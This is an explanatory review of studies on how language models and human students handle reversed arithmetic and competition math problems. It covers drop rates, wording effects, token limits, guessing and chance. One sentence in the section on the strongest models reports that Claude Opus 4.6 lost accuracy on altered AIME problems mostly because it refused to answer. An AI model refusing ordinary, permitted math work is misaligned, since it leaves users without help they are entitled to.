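| Reversal | 76 |
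| Distractor | 76 |
| Extra step | 61 |
| Deleted fact | 49 |

The model solved 74.2% of the original problems (89) and 63.3% of the reversed ones (76), a drop rate of 15%. Its combined arithmetic score was 57.1%, and using that as the reversal score would overstate the loss by more than half. In a sample this small, chance could easily shift any of these scores by several points.

Reversing a problem lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy here no more than adding a distractor did, and less than half as much as adding a step. This weakens the case for treating failure on a reversed problem as a special sign of shallow understanding.

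The errors also vary. In the problem about Carla's cookies, GPT-4 worked backwards correctly, and its only mistake was rounding two and a half dozen down to two.

GPT-3.5-Turbo made a more basic mistake on a problem about apples. Adam cuts 3 large apples into 5 slices each and 5 small ones into 3 slices each. He eats 15 slices and has 15 left. In the reversed problem, the 15 remaining slices are given and the number of small apples is unknown. Adam must have started with 15 + 15 = 30 slices. The large apples made 15 of these, so the other 15 came from 5 small apples.

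The model correctly found 15 slices from the large apples, but subtracted them from the 15 slices left over without adding back the ones Adam ate, which gave zero slices from small apples. It then wrote that the number had to be greater than zero because the problem says Adam cut some, but still answered 0.

With a different prompt, the same model let x be the number of small apples, wrote 15 + 3x = 30, and got x = 5. This one example is weak evidence that naming the unknown helps, but there is better evidence that it does.

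### Why GPT-3.5-Turbo's loss varied so much

Deb and colleagues tried two ways of getting GPT-3.5-Turbo to reword a blanked problem before solving it. Both gave the model a few worked examples, whose pattern it followed.

In one example, a grove has 15 trees, workers plant more, and there are then 21. The number planted is left blank. In the plain-language pattern, the workers "plant some trees", and the question is how many they planted. In the algebraic pattern, they plant x trees, and the question is the value of x. The facts and the answer, 6, are the same in both.

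| Wording | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 10.8% | 20.4% | 14.5% |
| Reworded in plain language | 19.7% | 32.6% | 40.5% |
| Reworded with x | 36.1% | 37.8% | 71.7% |

Rewording the problems with x more than tripled the score on GSM8K and raised it almost fivefold on MultiArith. The underlying problems hadn't changed, so most of the original loss on MultiArith can't have come from an inability to do the arithmetic.

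Deb and colleagues suggest that x makes the link between the missing value and the equations explicit. With a blank, the model has to infer how the supplied answer relates to the rest of the text. Using x also keeps the unknown in its original position in the sentence. In another of their problems, every second glass in a shop costs only a blank percentage of the full price, and it is easy to garble that sentence when replacing the blank with words.

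Part of the gain may have come from the rewording step itself, which gives the model more text to reason with before it answers. This experiment can't separate the effect of that extra text from the effect of the wording. It does show that a score on blanked problems can badly understate a model's ability.

Accuracy improved much less on SVAMP than on MultiArith, even though SVAMP problems need at most two operations. This is likely because some of the blanks in SVAMP replace numbers that don't affect the answer, such as the 82 children who get on the bus in one problem, which makes those problems unsolvable however they are reworded.

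The next table puts GPT-3.5-Turbo's GSM8K results from the three studies side by side.

| Study | Wording of the reversed problem | Original | Reversed | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deb and colleagues | Blank | 58.4% | 10.8% | 82% |
| Deb and colleagues | Reworded in plain language by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.4% | 19.7% | 66% |
| Deb and colleagues | Reworded with x by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.4% | 36.1% | 38% |
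| Guo and colleagues | Rewritten by GPT-4 | 77.4% | 52.2% | 33% |
| Li and colleagues | Drafted by GPT-4, corrected by people | 74.2% | 63.3% | 15% |

Without the blank, the first two studies found similar drop rates of 38% and 33%. Guo and colleagues got their result without calling the unknown x, so naming it isn't essential if the question is well written. The plain-language versions GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote probably contained mistakes that GPT-4's did not.

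Wording can't be the whole explanation, because scores on the original problems differ too, ranging from 58.4% to 77.4% on mostly the same GSM8K problems. Yu and colleagues list a still higher score for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 80.8%. The 58.4% score comes from Deb and colleagues, who also report that the same model solved 80% of the originals in a side experiment on 100 GSM8K problems. A gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance, so either those 100 problems were unusually easy or something in the main test lowered the model's score.

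Several differences between the studies could explain why their results differ. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5-Turbo several times under the same name, and Guo and colleagues used a version from November 2023, a month after Deb and colleagues first published their results. The studies also used different prompts, and Li and colleagues removed the randomness from the model's answers, while Deb and colleagues kept some. The test sets had 1,272, 800 and 120 problems.

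The choice of hidden quantity may also matter. Deb and colleagues always hid the second number in the text, even when that made the problem awkward. When GPT-4 writes the reversed problem, it can hide a number that leaves a natural question, and such questions may well be easier.

Llama 2 helps narrow this down because its weights don't change after release. The 70-billion-parameter version had a drop rate of 82% with blanks and 42% with GPT-4's rewritten problems, much the same pattern as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and a model update can't explain that difference. Deb and colleagues compressed Llama's weights to fit it on their hardware, which may be why it solved only 37.0% of the original problems in their test, compared with 52.1% in the other. But compression could explain the difference in drop rates only if it harmed reversed problems far more than ordinary ones, and there is no obvious reason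 why it would.

Wording and the choice of hidden quantity therefore best explain most of the difference. For a clearly worded reversed problem, a loss of about a third is a more reasonable estimate for GPT-3.5-Turbo than 82%. The true figure could be lower, since Li and colleagues found a loss of 15%, but their sample was small. GPT-4's fall from 92.8% to 38.6% may also overstate the loss on clearly worded problems, because it comes from the blank format and Deb and colleagues didn't report how GPT-4 performed with x.

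### Questions with an unknown x

A later test, MathCheck-GSM, used x from the start. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Is Your Model Really a Good Math Reasoner?* and built it from 129 GSM8K problems, chosen to cover solutions of two to eight steps evenly. Each problem comes in four versions: the original, a paraphrase, one with a distractor, and a reversal, which they call "scenario understanding". In their example, the original says that a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and asks for the total, which is 3. The reversed version says that the robe takes x bolts of blue and half that much white, gives the total of 3, and asks for x.

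A model's published score for each version is its average over four tasks: solving the problem, judging whether a problem gives enough information, judging whether a proposed solution is right, and finding the first mistake in a faulty solution. The score for the reversed version is therefore not the share of reversed problems that the model solved.

| Model | Average on originals | Average on reversed versions |
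|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.3 | 87.7 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 77.6 | 60.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65.4 | 55.4 |

All 26 language models scored lower on the reversed version than on the original, and 19 scored lower on it than on any of the other three versions. This consistency matters more than the size of any one gap, since a difference of two or three points means little with 129 problems. The strongest models lost only a few points, while Phi-3-Medium, a small Microsoft model, lost 17.

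Zhou and colleagues also report each model's average on the solving task across the four versions, which sets a lower limit on the best models' accuracy on reversed problems. GPT-4o averaged 95.0%, so it must have solved at least 80% of the reversed problems. It would have scored exactly 80% on them if it had solved every original, every paraphrase and every problem with a distractor, because (100 + 100 + 100 + 80) / 4 = 95, and more than 80% if it had missed any of the others. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 70B, which averaged 95.2%, must have solved at least 80.8%.

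In 2023, GPT-4 had solved 39% of the problems when they were written with blanks. Both the models and the wording had changed since then, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from each. By 2024, the best models could solve most reversed grade-school problems when the question was clear.

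## Do newer models fail on reversed competition problems?

Some newer models do much worse on reversed competition problems than on the originals, but others do much better. Part of these differences probably comes from how researchers ran the test. Most of the evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who gave 20 models both versions of problems from six benchmarks in May 2026, including MATH-500 and the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the strongest models of late 2026.

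### Twenty models, six benchmarks

Anyone can download the 20 models. They include Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3, Nvidia's Nemotron and two models from the French company Mistral. Three others carry the name DeepSeek-R1 but are small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of the much larger R1. A label such as 32B means that a model has about 32 billion parameters.

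The nine DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron and Qwen3 models are *reasoning models*, meaning their developers trained them to write long chains of thought. The other eleven usually write much shorter ones.

Each model answered every problem ten times, and its score is the share of those answers that were correct. Repeating the problems evens out much of the luck in a single run, but it doesn't make up for the small number of problems in some sets. The table gives the number of pairs in each set, how many of the 20 models scored higher or lower on the reversed problems, and the average change in percentage points.

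| Benchmark | Pairs | Models higher | Models lower | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96 | 5 | 15 | −3.0 |
| MGSM (11 languages) | 1,100 | 10 | 8 | −0.7 |
| AgentCoMa | 176 | 6 | 14 | −4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 100 | 12 | 7 | +0.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 28 | 8 | 12 | −2.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 28 | 14 | 6 | +8.6 |

Scores fell in 62 of the 120 comparisons, rose in 55 and stayed the same in three. By contrast, almost every model tested in 2023 and 2024 did worse on reversed problems.

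### Grade-school problems

Stronger models now do almost as well on reversed grade-school problems as on the originals. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 96.6% on the original GSM8K problems and 96.5% on the reversed ones. Weaker models still do considerably worse on the reversed problems. Llama3.2-3B, for example, fell from 48.1% to 37.9%.

| Model | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96.6 → 96.5 | 84.2 → 87.4 |
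| Gemma3-27B | 95.0 → 96.1 | 88.6 → 90.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.5 → 91.2 | 80.1 → 80.6 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 86.5 → 81.8 | 60.9 → 57.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 57.4 → 42.9 | 32.0 → 24.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 48.1 → 37.9 | 29.4 → 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2 → 19.0 | 11.8 → 9.8 |

Fifteen of the models scored above 80% on the original GSM8K problems, and they lost less than one point on average. The other five lost nine or ten points. Even the largest drop rate on GSM8K, 33% for Mistral-7B, was smaller than the 42% to 58% for the Llama 2 models that Guo and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems and wording.

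With 96 problems, chance could explain a few of these changes, but MGSM is a useful check because it is much larger. Llama3.2-3B lost eight points there too, and all five of the weaker models scored lower on both sets, so their losses are almost certainly real.

On AgentCoMa, which mixes arithmetic with common sense, some of the strongest models by contrast lost the most accuracy. Nemotron-32B fell from 71.3% to 43.8%, DeepSeek-R1-32B from 75.0% to 60.5%, and Qwen3-32B from 74.9% to 61.9%. The choice of 176 problems can't explain losses this large. A model can therefore handle reversed arithmetic almost perfectly and still struggle when the reversed problem also requires common sense.

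### Competition problems

Most score changes on MATH-500 were small. Scores rose for all six DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models and fell for all three Nemotron models, but none changed by more than seven points. Results on AIME were far less stable.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 69.0 → 74.2 | 56.8 → 37.5 | 41.8 → 28.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.2 → 64.5 | 40.0 → 31.8 | 32.1 → 22.9 |
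| Nemotron-32B | 54.4 → 47.8 | 32.5 → 21.1 | 20.0 → 13.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 79.0 → 75.5 | 25.0 → 26.8 | 16.4 → 43.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 74.2 → 71.4 | 20.7 → 33.2 | 14.3 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.1 → 67.9 | 12.1 → 18.2 | 4.6 → 36.8 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 50.4 → 54.1 | 8.2 → 4.3 | 1.1 → 23.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.9 → 11.8 | 0.4 → 2.9 | 0.0 → 7.9 |

DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 19 points on AIME 2024, while Gemma3-12B gained 32 points on AIME 2025, more than tripling its score.

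| Average score | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine reasoning models | 36.8 → 26.8 | 26.2 → 22.0 |
| Eleven other models | 7.9 → 11.4 | 4.3 → 23.4 |

All nine reasoning models did worse on the reversed AIME 2024 problems than on the originals, while all eleven other models did better on the reversed AIME 2025 problems than on the originals. The reasoning models scored six times as high as the other models on the original 2025 problems, but slightly lower than them on the reversed versions.

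Reversing a problem seems unlikely to remove all the benefit of long reasoning. It also seems unlikely that Gemma3-12B is better at reversed competition mathematics than DeepSeek-R1-32B, which beat it easily on the originals. Zhao and colleagues suggest that low starting scores and the small number of problems explain part of the large gains. The test also tightly limited the length of answers, and some of the hidden quantities may have been easy to guess.

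### How much could be chance?

The *standard error* of a score is the typical gap between the score on a random sample of problems and the score on a very large collection of similar ones. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

For a model that solves half of 28 problems, this is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 28) = 0.094, or about 9 percentage points. The formula assumes that a model either always solves a given problem or never does. Real models solve some problems only some of the time, so the true figure is a little smaller.

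The difference between two scores includes the error in both, so its standard error could reach 13 points if a model's results on the original and reversed problems were unrelated. The 19-point fall for DeepSeek-R1-32B is about one and a half times that, so an unlucky set of problems could have produced it. The 32-point rise for Gemma3-12B is nearly three times its own standard error, so chance is a much less likely explanation. However, it is one of the largest changes among 40 AIME comparisons, and a large change is more likely to occur by chance among that many.

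The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all answered the same 28 problems, so a few easy reversed problems would raise every model's score. The eleven non-reasoning models gained an average of 19 points on AIME 2025, equivalent to solving about five more of the 28 problems.

### The limit on answer length

Zhao and colleagues stopped each answer after 8,192 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) on AIME and after 4,096 on the other benchmarks. A reasoning model may reach the limit before it gives an answer, and it then gets no credit for that problem.

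Results from another project suggest that this happened often. In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu and colleagues tested several of the same models on the original MATH-500 and AIME 2024 problems with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The table compares scores on these problems under the two limits.

| Model | MATH-500, limit 4,096 | MATH-500, limit 16,000 | AIME 2024, limit 8,192 | AIME 2024, limit 16,000 |
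|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64.7 | 89.6 | 30.0 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 68.6 | 91.6 | 48.6 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 69.0 | 92.6 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.7 | 89.6 | 36.4 | 56.7 |

On MATH-500, all four models scored more than 20 points higher with the longer limit. The studies differed in other ways, including the choice of problems, but ordinary differences in sampling would not produce gaps that large. The answer lengths also suggest that the token limit caused the gaps. With the longer limit, DeepSeek-R1-32B used an average of 10,500 tokens per AIME 2024 problem and Qwen3-8B used 12,324, both well over the 8,192 that Zhao and colleagues allowed.

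A limit that applies to both versions distorts the comparison only if one version needs longer answers. There is some reason to think reversed problems do. Liu and colleagues selected ordinary benchmark problems that they judged easier to solve by working backwards, and models wrote longer answers to these than to the full sets. On MATH-500, for example, DeepSeek-R1-32B averaged 4,775 tokens on the selected problems, compared with 3,525 on the full set. If reversed AIME problems have a similar effect, the limit would cut off more answers to them, and reasoning models would lose points on problems they were on course to solve.

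This explanation is an inference, and it doesn't fit all the results. The DeepSeek-R1 models did better on the reversed MATH-500 problems, even though the limit on answer length was tighter there, so reversal can't always make answers longer. Rerunning the AIME test with a much higher limit would show how much of the drop in accuracy remains.

The same project provides weak evidence that the drop in accuracy would shrink. On its test of 300 problems, 100 of them reversed, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 91.3% under the longer limit, so it failed about 26. Even if every failure was on a reversed problem, it solved about 74 of the 100. But these reversed problems have no matching originals and may be easier than AIME problems, so they can't show how much accuracy the model lost through reversal.

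### Answers that are easy to guess

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. The answer to a reversed problem is a number from the original text, which is often small.

One problem from the 2024 contest defines p as the smallest prime for which some number of the form n⁴ + 1 is divisible by p², and asks for the smallest positive whole number m such that m⁴ + 1 is divisible by p². The answer is 110. The only numbers in the text are 4, 1 and 2, so the answer to any reversed version would be one of those. A model that couldn't solve the reversed problem would still have a fair chance of being right by guessing a small number.

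Guessing may explain why Mistral-7B scored higher on the reversed AIME 2025 problems than on the originals. It gave 280 answers to the original problems, ten for each, and none was correct. On the reversed problems, about 22 of its 280 answers (7.9%) were correct. If many of the hidden quantities were single digits, a model could reach that score mostly by guessing.

That models guess is also an inference, since we can't tell from the scores alone how a model reached its answers. Guessing probably explains only part of the stronger models' gains. Gemma3-12B was right 46.4% of the time, which is unlikely from guessing alone. Some of the reversed problems may be easier than the originals. The checking process described earlier discards reversals that Gemini-3-Flash can't solve, which would favour easier ones.

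### Which problems change?

A model's average score can be the same on original and reversed problems even if it solves some only in the original version and others only in the reversed one. To detect these differences, Zhao and colleagues sort each pair of problems into one of four *transition types*. They count a version as solved if most of a model's ten answers to it are right.

| Type | Original | Reversed |
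|---|---|---|
| TT | Right | Right |
| TF | Right | Wrong |
| FT | Wrong | Right |
| FF | Wrong | Wrong |

A model's accuracy is TT + TF on the original problems and TT + FT on the reversed ones, so the change in accuracy is FT − TF. If a model solves 70 of 100 problems in each version, it could have 70 TT and 30 FF, with the same result on both versions of every problem. It could also have 55 TT, 15 TF, 15 FT and 15 FF, in which case its result differs between versions on 30 problems even though its accuracy is the same.

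MATH-500 looks more like the second case. The average score over the 20 models barely changed after reversal, from 55.7% to 55.9%, but TF pairs made up 13.5% of the total. This means the models failed the reversed version of about a quarter of the problems they had solved. For the average to stay level, there must have been roughly as many pairs in which they failed the original and solved the reversed version.

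TF pairs made up between 11% and 16% of the total in each MGSM language and 7% to 8% in the two AIME sets. The AIME figure is low mainly because the models solved few of the original problems. They averaged about 21% on AIME 2024, so they failed the reversed versions of at least a third of the problems they had solved. The corresponding figure for AgentCoMa is unreliable because it comes from an appendix table that lists average accuracy on the original problems as 1.6%, although no model scored below 11% in the main results.

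Randomly pairing problems from two unrelated sets would also produce TF pairs. If a model solved 90% of each set, 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the pairs would be TF. If it solved half of each set, 25% would be. At the 20 models' MATH-500 scores, random pairing would give about 22% on average. The actual figure of 13.5% is well below that, so success on an original problem partly predicts success on its reversed version.

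It is harder to estimate how much an ordinary retest would change the results. Taking the majority of ten answers removes much of the noise, since a model that gets a problem right 90% of the time will almost never be wrong in most of ten runs. Luck should therefore matter less here than in earlier studies that used one answer per problem.

Other small changes to a problem can have a similar effect, however. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from outside mathematics, using logic problems about what is in front of or behind what. When irrelevant facts were present, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of the problems and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its average hardly changed. Large numbers of TF and FT pairs are therefore not evidence of a difficulty specific to reversal.

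On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, models from the same family had more failures in common than models from different families. For each pair of models, Zhao and colleagues divided the number of problems that were TF for both by the number that were TF for at least one. On MATH-500, this overlap averaged 0.38 for models from the same family and 0.18 for models from different families. On AIME 2025, the averages were 0.40 and 0.10. On GSM8K, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

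Models from the same family tend to share failures, which pure noise would not explain. Zhao and colleagues argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern either, because different families would then tend to fail on the same problems. They suggest causes particular to each family, such as shared training data, similar later training and memorised answers. The limit on answer length could be another cause, since models from one family tend to write answers of similar length and may run out of tokens on the same problems.

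### Are reversed problems harder than new numbers?

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tests models on GSM8K problems with new numbers. It turns each problem into a template with slots for names and quantities, as *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) explains. Every version of a problem has the same outline and asks for the same kind of answer.

Zhao and colleagues used this set to show that models often fail the reversed version of a problem after solving a version with new numbers. But selecting problems that a model has already solved makes some later failures inevitable. If problems from two unrelated sets are paired at random and a model solves 90% of each set, it will fail the second problem in about 10% of the pairs where it solved the first.

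A fairer comparison would also test the model with a second set of new numbers. Suppose it fails 8% of the problems it solved earlier when the numbers change again, and 20% when the problems are reversed. Then reversal accounts for the extra 12 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues compared GSM-Symbolic with two forms of reversal, one plain and one fully rewritten, but not with a second set of new numbers.

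The strongest models also made few errors on reversed problems. DeepSeek-R1-32B answered reversed GSM8K problems incorrectly only 3.5% of the time, so most of the extra failures must have come from weaker models.

A study of Bengali problems casts more doubt on the idea that reversing a problem makes it harder than changing its numbers does. *GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026) translated the altered problems from GSM-Plus into Bengali and tested six models with public weights on versions of 1,000 original problems. These are the scores when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

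| Model | Original | New numbers | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.6 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.3 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.8 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.3 | 68.1 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9 | 66.3 | 68.0 |

Only Qwen3-32B did clearly worse on reversed problems than on problems with new numbers. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, did better on the reversed ones. Adding a step to the calculation made problems much harder than either of these changes did, and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score to 70.5%.

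There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. With a plainer prompt, Qwen3-32B scored 14.0% on the originals but 47.5% on paraphrases of them, which suggests an error in recording its answers. We also can't tell from the scores whether a model solved the same problems in each version. Still, five of the six models scored at least about as well on reversed problems as on ones with new numbers. People also corrected the original English reversals, so awkward wording is less of a worry than in sets generated entirely automatically.

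### The strongest models

None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of 2026, so their evidence about the strongest models is indirect. Paul and colleagues say they left out GPT-4, Claude and Gemini because of cost. The models Zhao and colleagues scored all have public weights, and most are at least a year old.

Gemini-3-Flash, the commercial model used as a verifier in building the test, solved every problem in the final collection at least once, including 28 from each AIME year. This isn't a fair measure of its accuracy, because the process allowed retries and dropped problems it couldn't solve. But it shows that a fast, fairly cheap model could solve reversed versions of nearly all the AIME problems, at least when it could try again with a different hidden number.

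Leading models also do well on AIME problems changed in other ways. In the test by Golikov and colleagues, which scrambled the text in 13 ways and allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but mostly because the model refused to answer. The public-weight models Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B lost 53% and 47% of their accuracy, so results for smaller public models are a poor guide to how the best commercial ones perform. None of the 13 changes swaps a known number for an unknown one, so a model could do well on this test and still have trouble with reversed problems.

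The best systems can now solve much harder problems than those on AIME. In July 2026, the Chinese technology companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had scored 100% at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to an AFP story in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported full marks for each. The contest sets new problems every year, so the models can't have simply remembered the answers.

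Systems that can do this would probably not fail a large share of reversed AIME problems. They might still fail a few that they could solve in the original form, but counting those would require a paired test. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, still got some problems wrong among 171 from GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME that suit working backwards. But those were ordinary problems, with no reversed versions for comparison.

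*TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on theoretical physics, includes a harder example, which gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. None of the models solved it, including OpenAI's Astra, the best performer on the test. The person who wrote the problem could start from the equation and work out the curve, while the models had to find an equation from the curve. Working backwards like this can be much harder, even when a model has the relevant knowledge.

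## Is a reversed problem simply a harder problem?

Reversal makes some problems harder and others easier, depending on which number the researcher hides. People also find it harder to work back to a starting number than to work forward to a result. Models may therefore lose some accuracy on reversed problems just because those problems are harder, and the published tests can't show how much of the loss this explains.

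### Undoing steps and solving equations

Some reversed problems need the same number of steps as the original. In the earlier problem about Ann, her brother is twice her age and will be 21 in three years. To find her age, the solver subtracts 3 to get 18 and halves it to get 9. Each step uses only numbers the solver already has.

That isn't true of another problem, which Guo and colleagues showed to GPT-4 as a worked example. Morisette brings 5 apples and 8 oranges. Kael brings twice as many apples and half as many oranges. Morisette has 5 + 8 = 13 fruits and Kael has 10 + 4 = 14, so together they have 27. The reversed version gives the 27 and hides Morisette's 8 oranges. The last step of the original added 13 and 14, but the solver now knows neither number and so can't undo it. If x is the number of oranges Morisette brings, then

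5 + x + 10 + x/2 = 27,

which simplifies to 15 + 1.5x = 27, so x = 12 / 1.5 = 8. A solver who dislikes algebra can notice that there are 12 oranges in all and that Morisette has two for every one of Kael's. Either way, the solver has to reason about two unknown amounts at once, and the original never required that.

Hiding a different number in the same problem removes this complication. Suppose the hidden number is how many times as many apples Kael brings as Morisette. Kael has 27 − 13 = 14 fruits, of which 4 are oranges, so he has 10 apples, or twice Morisette's 5.

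Reversal can also make a problem easier by turning an equation into plain arithmetic. In a GSM8K problem that Li and colleagues quote, Betsy and Donovan make a meal in 98 minutes, and Betsy's part takes 18 minutes longer than Donovan's. The question is how long Betsy's part takes. If Donovan's part takes x minutes, then x + (x + 18) = 98, so x = 40 and Betsy's part takes 58 minutes. A reversed version could give Betsy's time as 58 minutes and leave the total unknown. Donovan's part would take 58 − 18 = 40 minutes, and the whole meal 58 + 40 = 98.

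Most original grade-school problems are probably more like the fruit problem than the meal problem, because writers tend to tell a story in order and ask how it ends. So reversal should make more of these problems harder than easier. Exceptions include problems where a solver can fill in the blank from the rest of the text.

### When a calculation becomes a search

In competition mathematics, there may be no steps to undo. In the earlier problem about keeping three people apart at a round table, a solver can count the 144 seatings for 7 people directly. If the problem gives the 144 and hides the 7, the solver needs a rule that works for any number of people, n. The rule is

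(n − 4)! × (n − 3) × (n − 4) × (n − 5),

where (n − 4)! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 4. No simple sequence of operations turns 144 back into n. The practical method is to try 6, which gives 12, and then 7, which gives 144.

Remainders work in a similar way. Dividing 2^7 = 128 by 11 leaves a remainder of 7. If the problem instead gives the remainder and asks for the exponent, between 1 and 10, the solver can try the powers of 2. Their remainders are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9 and then 7, so the exponent is 7. The search grows quickly as the divisor gets larger. When the divisor is a prime hundreds of digits long, a computer can still find the remainder almost instantly, but recovering the exponent is so hard that some encryption systems rely on that difficulty for their security.

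The hidden quantity in a reversed contest problem is often small, which keeps a search by trial and error short. But the search still takes more writing than a single calculation, and a model that uses it may reach a limit on answer length.

Finding a number can be much harder than checking one, even in grade-school problems. Deb and colleagues filled the blanks in their reversed GSM8K problems with either the right number or a wrong one, and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo whether the original answer then followed. It accepted 76% of the right numbers and rejected 93% of the wrong ones. It found the number itself in only 11% of the problems, or 36% after rewording them with x.

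The check was easier than it sounds, because the wrong numbers were two to ten times too large and a model that guessed would be right half the time. Still, the results suggest that the model could often follow the relation from the facts to the answer in problems where it couldn't work backward. This is a more specific weakness than not understanding how the quantities are related.

### How people do on similar problems

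Education researchers were studying a similar contrast in children long before language models existed. In a *result-unknown* problem, Sam has 4 stickers and gets 3 more, and the question is how many he has now. In a *start-unknown* problem, Sam has some stickers, gets 3 more and now has 7, and the question is how many he had at first.

*Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs of Early Algebra Development* (Nathan, Koedinger and Tabachneck, 1997) cites a study by Riley and Greeno in which first graders solved 100% of the result-unknown problems and 33% of the start-unknown ones. The likely reason is that children can act out a result-unknown problem with counters, but find a start-unknown problem harder to act out because they don't know how many counters to start with.

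This gap doesn't disappear with age. Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, gave teenagers two-step problems, more complex than those in earlier studies of young children such as Carpenter and Moser's. They tested 76 students at an urban high school, most of them in a first algebra course, and a second group of 171 algebra students from 24 classes at three schools. Each student had 18 minutes to solve eight problems without a calculator.

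In one result-unknown problem, Ted takes the $81.90 he earned as a waiter, subtracts $66 in tips, and divides the rest by the 6 hours he worked to find his hourly wage. In the matching start-unknown problem, he multiplies his hourly wage by 6, adds the $66, and gets $81.90. Both problems ask for the wage and lead to the same calculation, (81.90 − 66) / 6 = $2.65. The only difference is whether the story describes the steps in the order the solver needs them or in reverse.

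The first group solved 66% of the result-unknown problems and 52% of the start-unknown ones. The second group solved 72% and 49%. Their performance drop rates were 21% and 32%, respectively. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost between 15% and 33% on reversed GSM8K problems that GPT-4 had written out in full. The problems were different, so the comparison is loose, but a loss of this size is evidently not limited to machines.

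Koedinger and Nathan also presented the same calculations without a story, either in words ("Starting with some number, if I multiply it by 6…") or as an equation. Nathan and colleagues give pooled scores for both groups of students.

| Format | Result unknown | Start unknown | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 78% | 59% | 24% |
| Equation in words | 72% | 51% | 29% |
| Equation in symbols | 55% | 31% | 44% |

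Start-unknown problems were harder in every format, but the format mattered about as much as the position of the unknown. The students did slightly better on start-unknown stories than on result-unknown equations.

Their written work helps explain why. On start-unknown stories, students worked backwards one step at a time in half of their attempts and translated the story into algebra in only 5%. In others, they guessed and checked. One student, looking for a number that gives 2.81 when multiplied by 0.37 and increased by 0.22, tried 2 and 5 before reaching 7. When the problem was an equation in symbols, students left it blank 32% of the time.

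Working backwards solves these problems because the unknown appears only once in each. Koedinger and Nathan left out equations with the unknown on both sides, so their results may understate how hard people would find a problem like the one about Morisette's oranges.

People and models don't have exactly the same difficulties. Symbols put these students off, while replacing a blank with x made reversed problems much easier for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A sentence containing an x isn't the same as a bare equation, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that whatever is hard for a beginner is equally hard for a model.

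Small changes in wording can also greatly affect how well people solve a problem. Koedinger and Nathan cite an experiment by Hudson in which nursery-school children saw 5 birds and 3 worms. Only 17% could say how many more birds there were than worms, but 83% could say how many birds wouldn't get a worm, although the numbers and the unknown were the same.

In *Reversibility of Thought*, Ramful and Olive (2008) interviewed two eighth-grade students as they worked back to missing values in a table where one quantity falls as the other rises. The particular numbers also affected whether the students could reverse their reasoning. In a problem of this kind, for example, if 6 taps fill a tank in 4 minutes, filling it in 3 minutes would take 6 × 4 / 3 = 8 taps, but filling it in 5 would take an awkward 4.8.

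A study of two students can't show how common such difficulties are. Ramful (2009) followed up in *Reversible Reasoning in Multiplicative Situations* by studying three pairs of above-average middle-school students working on fractions and ratios, but this study also examined how students reason rather than how often they fail. The evidence that people find working backwards harder comes mainly from the larger studies of children and algebra students.

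### Do the human results excuse the models?

If people who understand a problem also do worse when it is reversed, a drop in a model's score isn't by itself a sign of brittle reasoning. One reply is that competent adults don't lose accuracy on reversed problems. Another is that children and beginners lose accuracy because their understanding is incomplete.

The evidence about adults comes from three people whom Li and colleagues recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. Each had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks and passed a nine-question exam. The test contained 50 GSM8K problems and eight altered versions of each, 450 problems in all. The adults did slightly better on the altered versions (98.75%) than on the originals (96.77%).

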